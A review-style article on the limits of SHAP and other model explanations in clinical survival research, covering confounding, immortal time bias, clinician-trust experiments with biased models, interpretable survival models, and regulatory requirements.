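A SHAP dependence plot shows a variable's values on one axis and its attributions on the other. Researchers often treat the value at which the attribution changes from negative to positive as a medical threshold.

A SHAP plot can cross zero where the risk has no threshold. In a Cox model where each affected lymph node adds 0.1 to the log-hazard, the SHAP value for node count is zero at the reference population's average. If patients average three affected nodes at one hospital and five at another, and each hospital uses its own patients as the reference, the plot crosses zero at three nodes in the first and five in the second, even though each node adds the same amount to the log-hazard in both.

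Ladbury and colleagues describe one of their own studies, in which SHAP plots led them to suggest that radiotherapy after surgery might help patients whose lung cancer had spread to at least three nearby lymph nodes. Two randomised trials, LungART and PORT-C, had suggested no benefit from this treatment. A benefit limited to some patients might not show in a trial's overall result, so the idea is worth testing. A good test would be to estimate from the trial data whether the effect of radiotherapy changes with the number of affected nodes.

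### A drug given to sicker patients

Confounding by indication occurs when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose some transplant recipients have severe complications and others have mild ones. A drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, but doctors give it mainly to the severe group.

| Complications | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
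| Severe | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

If the records don't include severity, an accurate model predicts a 25% risk for a treated patient, compared with an average of 20.5%, so the drug's SHAP attribution is +4.5 percentage points. The attribution correctly describes the model, but if doctors stopped using the drug because of it, deaths would rise from 205 to 250.

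Recording severity helps, but the result then depends on the type of SHAP. For a treated patient with severe complications, the drug lowers risk by 10 points. Marginal SHAP gives the drug −4.0 points, while conditional SHAP gives it +1.3 because receiving the drug is a sign of severe illness.

*Shifting Determinants of Mortality Risk After Orthotopic Heart Transplantation* (Koritsánszky, Szentgróti and colleagues, 2025) covers 581 heart recipients in Budapest. Within 30 days, 15.6% of those given terlipressin had died, compared with 7.6% of the others. For norepinephrine, 8.6% of those given the drug had died, compared with 25% of the others. Both drugs raise blood pressure, so it is unlikely that one doubles the risk of death and the other cuts it by two thirds. Doctors may have reserved terlipressin for the sickest patients, and some patients may have died before anyone could give them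 norepinephrine.

Confounding also affects variables other than drugs. Ladbury and colleagues discuss a prostate cancer study in which SHAP ranked synoptic reporting, a standard format for pathology results, second only to age as a predictor of survival. They suggest that a SHAP plot like this could lead to policy changes. A standard format might help doctors choose treatments, but hospitals that use it may also provide better care in other ways.

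*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal statements from published papers that attributions don't support, such as the claim that one variable is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". It notes that some attributions can have a causal meaning if the model is accurate enough and the analyst has correctly specified which variables affect which, using knowledge that has to come from outside the model.

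### Mediators, selection and later measurements

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. Suppose rejection kills heart recipients only by weakening the new heart, so that heart function is the mediator. A model that includes both rejection and a later measurement of heart function can predict death from heart function alone. If it does, marginal SHAP gives rejection an attribution of zero, even though preventing rejection would save lives.

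Past transplant decisions can also hide a risk. If a centre accepts 70-year-olds only when their heart and kidneys are excellent, its older recipients may survive as well as its younger ones, and age then gets little attribution. That low attribution would not justify accepting every 70-year-old, because the model has no data on the candidates the centre turned down.

A variable can get an attribution because it helps the model interpret another variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses cases where a measurement depends on both the outcome and a second variable. Creatinine, for example, rises when the kidneys fail, but it is also higher in muscular people. Among patients with the same creatinine, those with more muscle tend to have better kidney function, so muscle can get a favourable attribution in a model of kidney failure even though building muscle would not protect the kidneys.

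Variables recorded after the landmark can cause a different problem, immortal time bias. *Explainable Machine Learning (XAI) for Survival in Bone Marrow Transplantation Trials* (Passera et al., 2023) fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to data from 231 patients and explained them with SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME. One of the eight variables was chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The disease develops after the transplant, so patients who get it must have survived until then, which can make it look protective. For one patient, the Cox model treated the disease as favourable and the forest did not. The study had no separate test set to help decide between the models.

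A 62-year-old woman died of breast cancer 102 months after her transplant. SurvSHAP(t) identified her age and sex as the main unfavourable factors, and Passera and colleagues linked this to her cause of death. But the models predicted death from any cause, so they would have given her identical attributions if she had died of an infection. SurvLIME ranked age and a previous viral infection as the most unfavourable factors and did not single out her sex.

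### Rejection after heart transplantation

Koritsánszky and colleagues trained random forests to predict death within 30 days and within a year, then used SHAP to compare which variables mattered for each prediction. From the models that used only preoperative variables, they concluded that acute stress on the body drove the early predictions, while kidney function and frailty became more important later. The 30-day model had an AUC of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75), so it may have been no better than guessing. The two outcomes also overlap, since 58 of the 102 deaths within a year occurred in the first 30 days.

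Adding postoperative variables raised the 30-day AUC to 0.98. Days in intensive care became the most important variable, averaging 6.4 for patients who died within 30 days and 21.2 for the others. Death ends a stay in intensive care, so this variable partly reflects the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

Rejection did not emerge as an important predictor, even at one year. The researchers interpreted this as "reflecting the adequacy of care and surveillance", because the hospital monitors its patients with regular biopsies. Prompt treatment may well have prevented deaths from rejection, but the published patient counts suggest another explanation. The one-year figures below exclude 24 patients with no recorded one-year outcome.

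| Deaths | Recorded rejection | No recorded rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 4 of 116 (3.4%) | 54 of 465 (11.6%) |
| Within one year | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 84 of 442 (19.0%) |
| From day 30 to one year, among patients alive at day 30 | 14 of 111 (12.6%) | 30 of 388 (7.7%) |

Rejection looks protective in the first two rows. A patient who dies on the third day has had little time for a biopsy to find rejection, so most early deaths are counted in the group without rejection. Among patients who survived the first 30 days, the pattern reverses. The difference of 4.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +12, and the counts don't show when each rejection occurred. Still, early deaths could have prevented the model from detecting a harmful effect of rejection.

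The modelling procedure could also explain the result. The researchers first reduced the variables to between 15 and 25, and any variable they dropped would get no attribution, whatever its effect. If they kept rejection, the attribution may have gone to its consequences, such as kidney damage or the need for mechanical support, or to other correlated variables. The published table records rejection only as present or absent, which puts a mild, quickly treated episode in the same category as one that destroys the graft. With only 18 deaths among patients with rejection, a moderate effect would also be hard to detect.

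Even if good care explains the low attribution for rejection, the attribution can't show that it does. A low attribution is equally consistent with rejection being harmless and the biopsies unnecessary, which would support the opposite policy. To find out whether monitoring works, researchers would have to compare similar patients on different biopsy schedules.

### A liver cancer study that kept SHAP exploratory

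Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretransplant albumin-to-globulin ratio and long-term outcomes after liver transplantation*, drew a more cautious conclusion from a high SHAP attribution. They studied 254 people in Beijing who had received a liver transplant for liver cancer, 85 of whom died during follow-up. In a random survival forest, the ratio of albumin to globulin, two groups of blood proteins, ranked above every tumour characteristic by SHAP.

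They called this analysis exploratory and instead chose the variables for their main Cox model (age, sex, liver function and four tumour measures) on clinical grounds. After adjustment for these, each one-standard-deviation increase in the protein ratio was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.84). They then applied the unchanged model to 58 patients at a hospital in Tianjin. Adding the ratio raised the C-index from 0.645 to 0.686, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

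Liu and colleagues differed most clearly from the heart study in how they handled rejection. They treated rejection status as missing in the many records that lacked it, instead of assuming that no rejection had occurred. They also left events after the transplant out of the main model, because these could be steps between the protein ratio and death.

The researchers focused on this ratio after comparing five nutritional measures in the same patients, which tends to exaggerate the strength of the best one. The forest also included microscopic tumour invasion of blood vessels, which pathologists usually confirm only after the liver is removed, so its SHAP ranking doesn't describe a prediction made before surgery. The researchers conclude that the ratio may complement established tumour measures. They don't claim that raising a patient's albumin would prolong survival, and their adjusted analysis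 couldn't establish that.

### Recommending a change in care

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Risk stratification for adjuvant radiotherapy in pathologic T3N0 rectal cancer*, trained a DeepSurv model on American registry data from patients whose rectal cancer had grown through the bowel wall but not reached the lymph nodes. SHAP ranked CEA, a blood marker, first, which the researchers considered biologically plausible. They divided patients by predicted risk and suggested that doctors prioritise radiotherapy for the high-risk group and possibly omit it for the low-risk group.

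The ranking of CEA has no bearing on whether radiotherapy works. The evidence for the recommendation comes from comparing treated and untreated patients within each risk group:

| Patients in the American data | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy | Hazard ratio for death from rectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 409 | 29 | 0.31 |
| Low risk | 729 | 244 | 0.77 |
| All, adjusted for other variables | 1,138 | 273 | 0.99 |

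Radiotherapy seems helpful in both risk groups but not in the cohort as a whole. This may be because radiotherapy was itself one of the variables in the risk score that the researchers used to form the groups. Suppose radiotherapy has no effect, but the model adds one point to each treated patient's score. Patients have one to four points from other variables, and a total of four or more counts as high risk. In the high-risk group, treated patients then have three or four other points, while untreated patients all have four. In the low-risk group, treated patients have one or two other points, while untreated patients have one to three. The treated patients are healthier on average in both groups, so radiotherapy appears to work in both.

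The model put 36% of treated patients but only 11% of untreated patients in the high-risk group, which fits this explanation. The difference could also arise if doctors chose radiotherapy for patients with worse tumours. Calculating the score without the treatment variable would remove the first problem but not the second, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish a causal effect. Their external cohort also had only 18 high-risk patients. This matters because American treatment guidelines have already cited their earlier Cox study, which reached a similar conclusion.

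*Development and validation of a prognostic model for stage IV breast cancer* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that compares a woman's predicted survival with and without removal of the breast tumour. Because stage IV cancer has already spread to other organs, it is unclear whether the operation helps. SHAP ranked the tumour's HER2 status, chemotherapy, two hormone receptors and age as the five most important variables. Surgery's absence from the top five doesn't show that it has no effect, for the same reasons as with rejection.

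Changing the surgery entry in the tool shows how the model's prediction changes, but that change estimates the benefit of surgery only if the women who had surgery were otherwise comparable to those who didn't. The researchers matched 2,866 women who had surgery with 2,866 who didn't, using characteristics such as age, tumour type and sites of spread, and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.61. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how fit a woman was for an operation. Immortal time bias may also make surgery look more beneficial than it was, and the registry lacks the treatment dates needed to correct for it.

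The randomised trials that Wang and colleagues cite had conflicting results. One found longer survival with surgery after ten years, while an Indian trial found no clear benefit. In a third, survival tended to be shorter with surgery, but the difference was not statistically significant. A doctor who treats the tool's two predictions as what would happen under each of two choices would be relying on weaker evidence than these trials provide.

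### From an attribution to a tested hypothesis

Attributions can still reveal data errors that researchers would otherwise miss. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a model meant to predict new cases of high blood pressure. SHAP gave large attributions to blood pressure drugs, which suggested that some patients already had the condition but lacked a diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model. The AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.922, so no one would have noticed the error from the AUC alone.

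SHAP can also suggest hypotheses, especially about nonlinear effects and interactions between variables that a researcher would not have thought to add to a Cox model. Ladbury and colleagues defend this use, while noting that most of the studies they reviewed lacked external validation. A surprising attribution takes little work to produce and can be a good reason to start a proper study.

The next step is usually an adjusted analysis of existing data. According to *Decoding the genomic symphony*, this adds three steps to SHAP: defining the effect to estimate, drawing a diagram of which variables cause which, and checking whether the result holds under different assumptions. The diagram helps researchers adjust for causes of both treatment and outcome without adjusting for mediators. In the invented drug example, they can adjust for severity only because it was recorded. They would compare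 patients with the same severity, then average over all 1,000. The estimated risk is 17.5% if everyone receives the drug and 25% if nobody does, so the drug lowers it by 7.5 percentage points.

In target-trial emulation, researchers first describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then imitate it with existing records. For breast surgery, the trial might enrol women who are alive and fit for an operation six months after diagnosis. Follow-up would start at that point both for women who have surgery then and for those who don't, so neither group is credited with the months already survived. This would require a more detailed source than the registry, with treatment dates and a record of fitness.

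A randomised trial also accounts for differences that nobody recorded, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In the drug example, about half of each group would have severe complications, and the death rates would be close to 17.5% and 25%. A trial would need about 460 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The Budapest centre performed 581 heart transplants in 13 years, so a trial of this size in heart recipients would need many hospitals.

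## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Hospitals can also show attributions to clinicians alongside a model's predictions. In 2022, Ladbury and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to give doctors an intuitive understanding of complex cancer models and so help bring those models into the clinic. An explanation may change how much clinicians trust the model, how often they follow its advice, how often their final decisions are right, and how patients fare, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the next. For example, a surgeon could find a SHAP plot convincing and wrongly accept a kidney because of it.

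Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, and two had null or mixed results. The studies lacked data on patient outcomes. Most involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

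### Trust in right and wrong advice

Researchers sometimes treat trust as evidence that a system works. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports a survey in which 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. The paper calls the survey results a strong validation of its approach, but the survey didn't test whether the cardiologists would also have trusted a wrong prediction.

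*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians, using a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. All three increased self-reported trust, and attributions had the strongest effects. However, the researchers had chosen five artificial patients whom an expert also considered high-risk, so trusting the model was appropriate every time.

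A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model advises on yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the share of cases in which its advice is right, a the share of right advice that clinicians follow, and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. The share of correct decisions is then

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

The table applies this to a good model and to a patient group in which the model is badly biased.

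| Effect of the explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions if the model is right in 80 of 100 cases | Correct decisions if it is right in 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78 | 64 |
| Clinicians follow all advice more often | 95% | 60% | 84 | 62 |
| Clinicians distinguish right from wrong advice better | 95% | 40% | 88 | 74 |

An explanation that only makes a model's advice more persuasive helps when the model is good and does harm when the model is bad. For this reason, Asan and colleagues argue in a review, cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

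Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not predict their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on prescribing in intensive care, found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the AI's advice. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change trust, satisfaction or understanding.

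### Experiments with biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong advice. 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician first diagnosed two cases without AI, then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

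According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which gave clinicians who understood the maps a clue that the model was flawed.

The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have prevented more than half of the loss of accuracy or slightly increased it, but they clearly did not eliminate it.

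Other experiments also give little sign that explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which ten clinicians followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw, including SHAP. In another, which covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps with or without numerical attributes did not reduce reliance on wrong advice.

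Eye tracking suggests one reason why explanations may not help clinicians catch a model's errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while they considered a model's advice. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, as Ud Din and colleagues note in their review.

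### Experiments in cancer diagnosis

Oncology has larger experiments than most specialties, but they concern diagnosis, not survival. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested a system that names suspicious features of a mole and marks where they are. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Adding the explanation raised trust by 17.5% but hardly changed accuracy. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with the explanation and 63% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

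Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and an improved system. This time the explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a significant gain. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so this amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. All of them had already diagnosed the same images without explanations, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images a second time.

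Chanda and colleagues suggest that they found a benefit because the new system was more accurate, showed only its most confident explanation and left dermatologists with fewer other tasks.

The table shows these results alongside those for respiratory failure and for a brain MRI study from the review by Ud Din and colleagues.

| Task and clinicians | Accuracy without AI | With the prediction | With prediction and explanation |
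|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, 457 clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, same clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain MRI, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma 2024, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma 2025, 76 dermatologists | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Where researchers measured all three stages with a good model, most of the improvement came from the prediction. This also affects how to read the 23 positive studies of decision-making in the review. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but 5.2 of those six percentage points came before the neurosurgeons saw an explanation. After they saw the explanations, 31% of the changes they made were wrong.

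There are fewer results from daily practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an emergency department gave 45 physicians heat maps and predictions for chest X-rays, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A different study at three centres reported a significant improvement.

None of these experiments tested a transplant decision or an explanation of a survival curve. The tendency to follow wrong advice probably carries over to both, since it has appeared in several specialties. It could be stronger there because wrong advice is harder to detect. A transplant team can't tell from examining a donor whether age has raised the hazard by the stated amount, whereas a dermatologist can check a named feature against the image. A biopsy also soon settles the dermatologist's diagnosis, but the transplant team may wait years to learn how the graft did. Even then, one graft failure doesn't prove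 that a predicted risk of 10% was wrong. The small benefits in the table are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the task and the kind of explanation.

The most relevant work in cancer treatment is qualitative. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes a study by Naiseh and colleagues, who interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about five kinds of explanation for prescribing advice. The participants generally liked explanations but remained sceptical. The study can't show whether explanations would have improved their prescribing.

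### How clinicians read a SHAP plot

A SHAP plot for one patient usually has a bar for each variable, and the bars add up to the difference between the average prediction and the patient's prediction. The most widely used software colors a bar red if the variable raises the model's output and blue if it lowers it, so red indicates a worse prognosis when the output is risk but a better one when it is survival. In the same software's summary plots, which show each patient as a dot, red means that the variable has a high value. A clinician who has learned to read one of these plots can easily misread another.

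Rescaling attributions can also make them harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues subtracted the average attribution from each attribution and divided the result by the standard deviation. In their example, a patient's oxygen setting had a score of 4.5, which shows that it stood out from the other variables but not how much it raised the risk. The score would still be 4.5 if every attribution were ten times smaller. Subtracting the average can also make a small positive attribution negative, so a variable that raised the risk appears to have lowered it.

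Clinicians may also read a bar as how much the prediction would change if the variable changed. In the two-factor model used earlier, a clinician who did this would underestimate the effect of smoking on the prediction by more than half.

It is unclear how often clinicians make each of these mistakes, but several studies suggest that they find the plots difficult. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which concerns the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. Asking clinicians whether they understand is unreliable. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as low-risk, participants often understood less than they thought they did.

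The format of an explanation may matter as much as the method that produces it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust in Healthcare* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, which removes one variable at a time, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but much of the difference came from a preference for text over charts.

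Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked SHAP for a quick overview. When a prediction seemed uncertain, several also wanted counterfactuals, which show what would have to differ for the prediction to change. Clinicians may wrongly think a SHAP bar shows this.

### Showing how certain the model is

An alternative is to tell clinicians how likely the model is to be right. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested this with 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The model was correct about 81% of the time. When it displayed a confidence below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when it displayed no confidence score. This response is sensible if the model is less accurate when its confidence is low.

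The effect on accuracy is less clear. The paper reports a significant drop of 1.5 points with high-confidence scores and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points with low-confidence ones. For both results to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times as uncertain as the first, which suggests a misprint. All the clinicians also completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

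In the 2024 melanoma experiment, displaying the system's confidence had no such effect on trust. Clinicians gave almost identical trust scores to confident and uncertain predictions (6.95 and 6.96 out of 10), even though the researchers had calibrated the confidence scores. Calibration is essential because a displayed confidence of 90% misleads clinicians if only 75% of such predictions are right.

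Clinicians may find the model's output over time more informative than an attribution. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a graph of the predictions for successive five-second windows convinced the clinicians, who compared it with their own judgement. The developers had expected to need SHAP, LIME or heat maps. A transplant clinic could similarly plot how a patient's predicted graft survival has changed from visit to visit.

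### What to tell a patient about a survival curve

A survival probability already expresses uncertainty, but patients can easily misunderstand it. If the curve is at 61% after five years, the model predicts that 61 of 100 patients with the same recorded characteristics will be alive then. The model doesn't predict which 61, and the figure doesn't mean that the patient will live for 61% of the five years. The doctor also needs to update the figure at later visits, because a patient who has survived the first year has a better chance of reaching the original five-year date.

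The doctor should separately tell the patient how well such predictions have matched outcomes at that hospital. If only 50 of every 100 similar patients there have survived five years, the 61% prediction would mislead the patient even if the doctor explained it clearly.

Little research has examined how transplant patients respond to AI. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* (2026) reports that, in the limited evidence available, patients' attitudes to AI in high-stakes decisions vary and depend partly on how well staff communicate. It recommends that future trials include patient-reported outcomes.

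### Explanation or validation

Supporters argue that explanations help people find errors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* cites a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The visit reflects what staff and family already believe about the patient's chances, and the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. A closer look at the model, outside any bedside decision, was enough to reveal this. Explanations may be more useful to the people who build and audit a model, who have time to investigate, than to a clinician who has only a few minutes with one patient.

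Explanations can also help people contest a decision. If a plot shows a psychiatric history that the patient never had, the patient or doctor can correct the record and rerun the model. A doctor responsible for a decision may want to give reasons for it, but an attribution gives reasons for the model's output. The doctor still has to decide whether they are good reasons for treating this patient.

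The main argument against post-hoc explanations is that they reassure people without good cause. The 2024 melanoma paper summarises an objection by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If a heat map highlights part of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, they will assume the model used that feature, though it may have used something else in the same place. The explanation then confirms what the dermatologist already thinks. Rudin therefore opposes post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions.

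Ghassemi and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, argue that thorough internal and external validation is a better safeguard. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects similar arguments, including the view that clinicians who are satisfied that a model is accurate and reliable don't need to know how it reached each recommendation. Others quoted there reply that patients can't be expected to trust decisions about their lives when nobody can trace how the model reached them.

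*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gives this second group little support, at least on accuracy. In the experiment, 121 participants received AI advice together with either the model's performance figures, the contribution of each variable, or similar cases. They detected 62%, 60% and 62% of infections respectively, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. Showing the contribution of each variable was no better than stating how well the model performs.

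Validation measures performance across a group, so it can't detect that one patient's creatinine was entered in the wrong units. An attribution might expose the error, but the biased-model experiments make it unsafe to rely on clinicians noticing. An automatic check for impossible values would be more dependable.

### Survival models that need no separate explanation

Rudin's objection doesn't apply to models that people can read directly. For survival data, these include a Cox model with a few variables, a single survival tree and an additive model, in which the hazard is

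h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)).

Each f is a curve for one variable, such as donor age, and can bend to fit the data. A clinician can read the contribution of any age from a chart, and the contributions of all the variables add up exactly to the model's score. The model includes interactions only if the developer adds them, for example as a separate chart for a pair of variables.

On tabular data, readable models such as regression seem to be nearly as accurate as less readable ones. In the comparisons described earlier, machine learning usually predicted little better than regression, although boosting did better on some large datasets. However, people can still fail to foresee the effects of a readable formula, as the UK liver score showed.

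Images are harder, because pixels have no clinical meaning. The 2024 melanoma system therefore detects features that dermatologists recognise and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Relying on these features did not reduce balanced accuracy, which was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. However, 14 dermatologists had to annotate 3,611 images to train the system.

Chanda and colleagues later relaxed this design so that they could also train on images without annotations. Their newer system produces the diagnosis and the list of features from separate output layers. This helped it reach 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, but the features it lists may no longer be the ones that determined the diagnosis. Dermatologists may have benefited from having a list of things to check, whether or not it accurately described how the model reached its diagnosis.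 Neither version predicts survival.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist published in 2024 for studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it should describe a model in enough detail for others to use and test it, and report its performance, including calibration, but they do not have to use SHAP or LIME.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has specific rules for decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. These rules may not cover a prediction that a doctor weighs independently. Some medical papers overstate what the regulation requires. The 2024 melanoma paper, for example, states that all algorithm-based decisions must be interpretable by end users.

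The EU AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing these systems must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation. As adopted in 2024, it applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

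According to the University of Michigan, the US FDA has called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, regardless of how well its outputs are explained.
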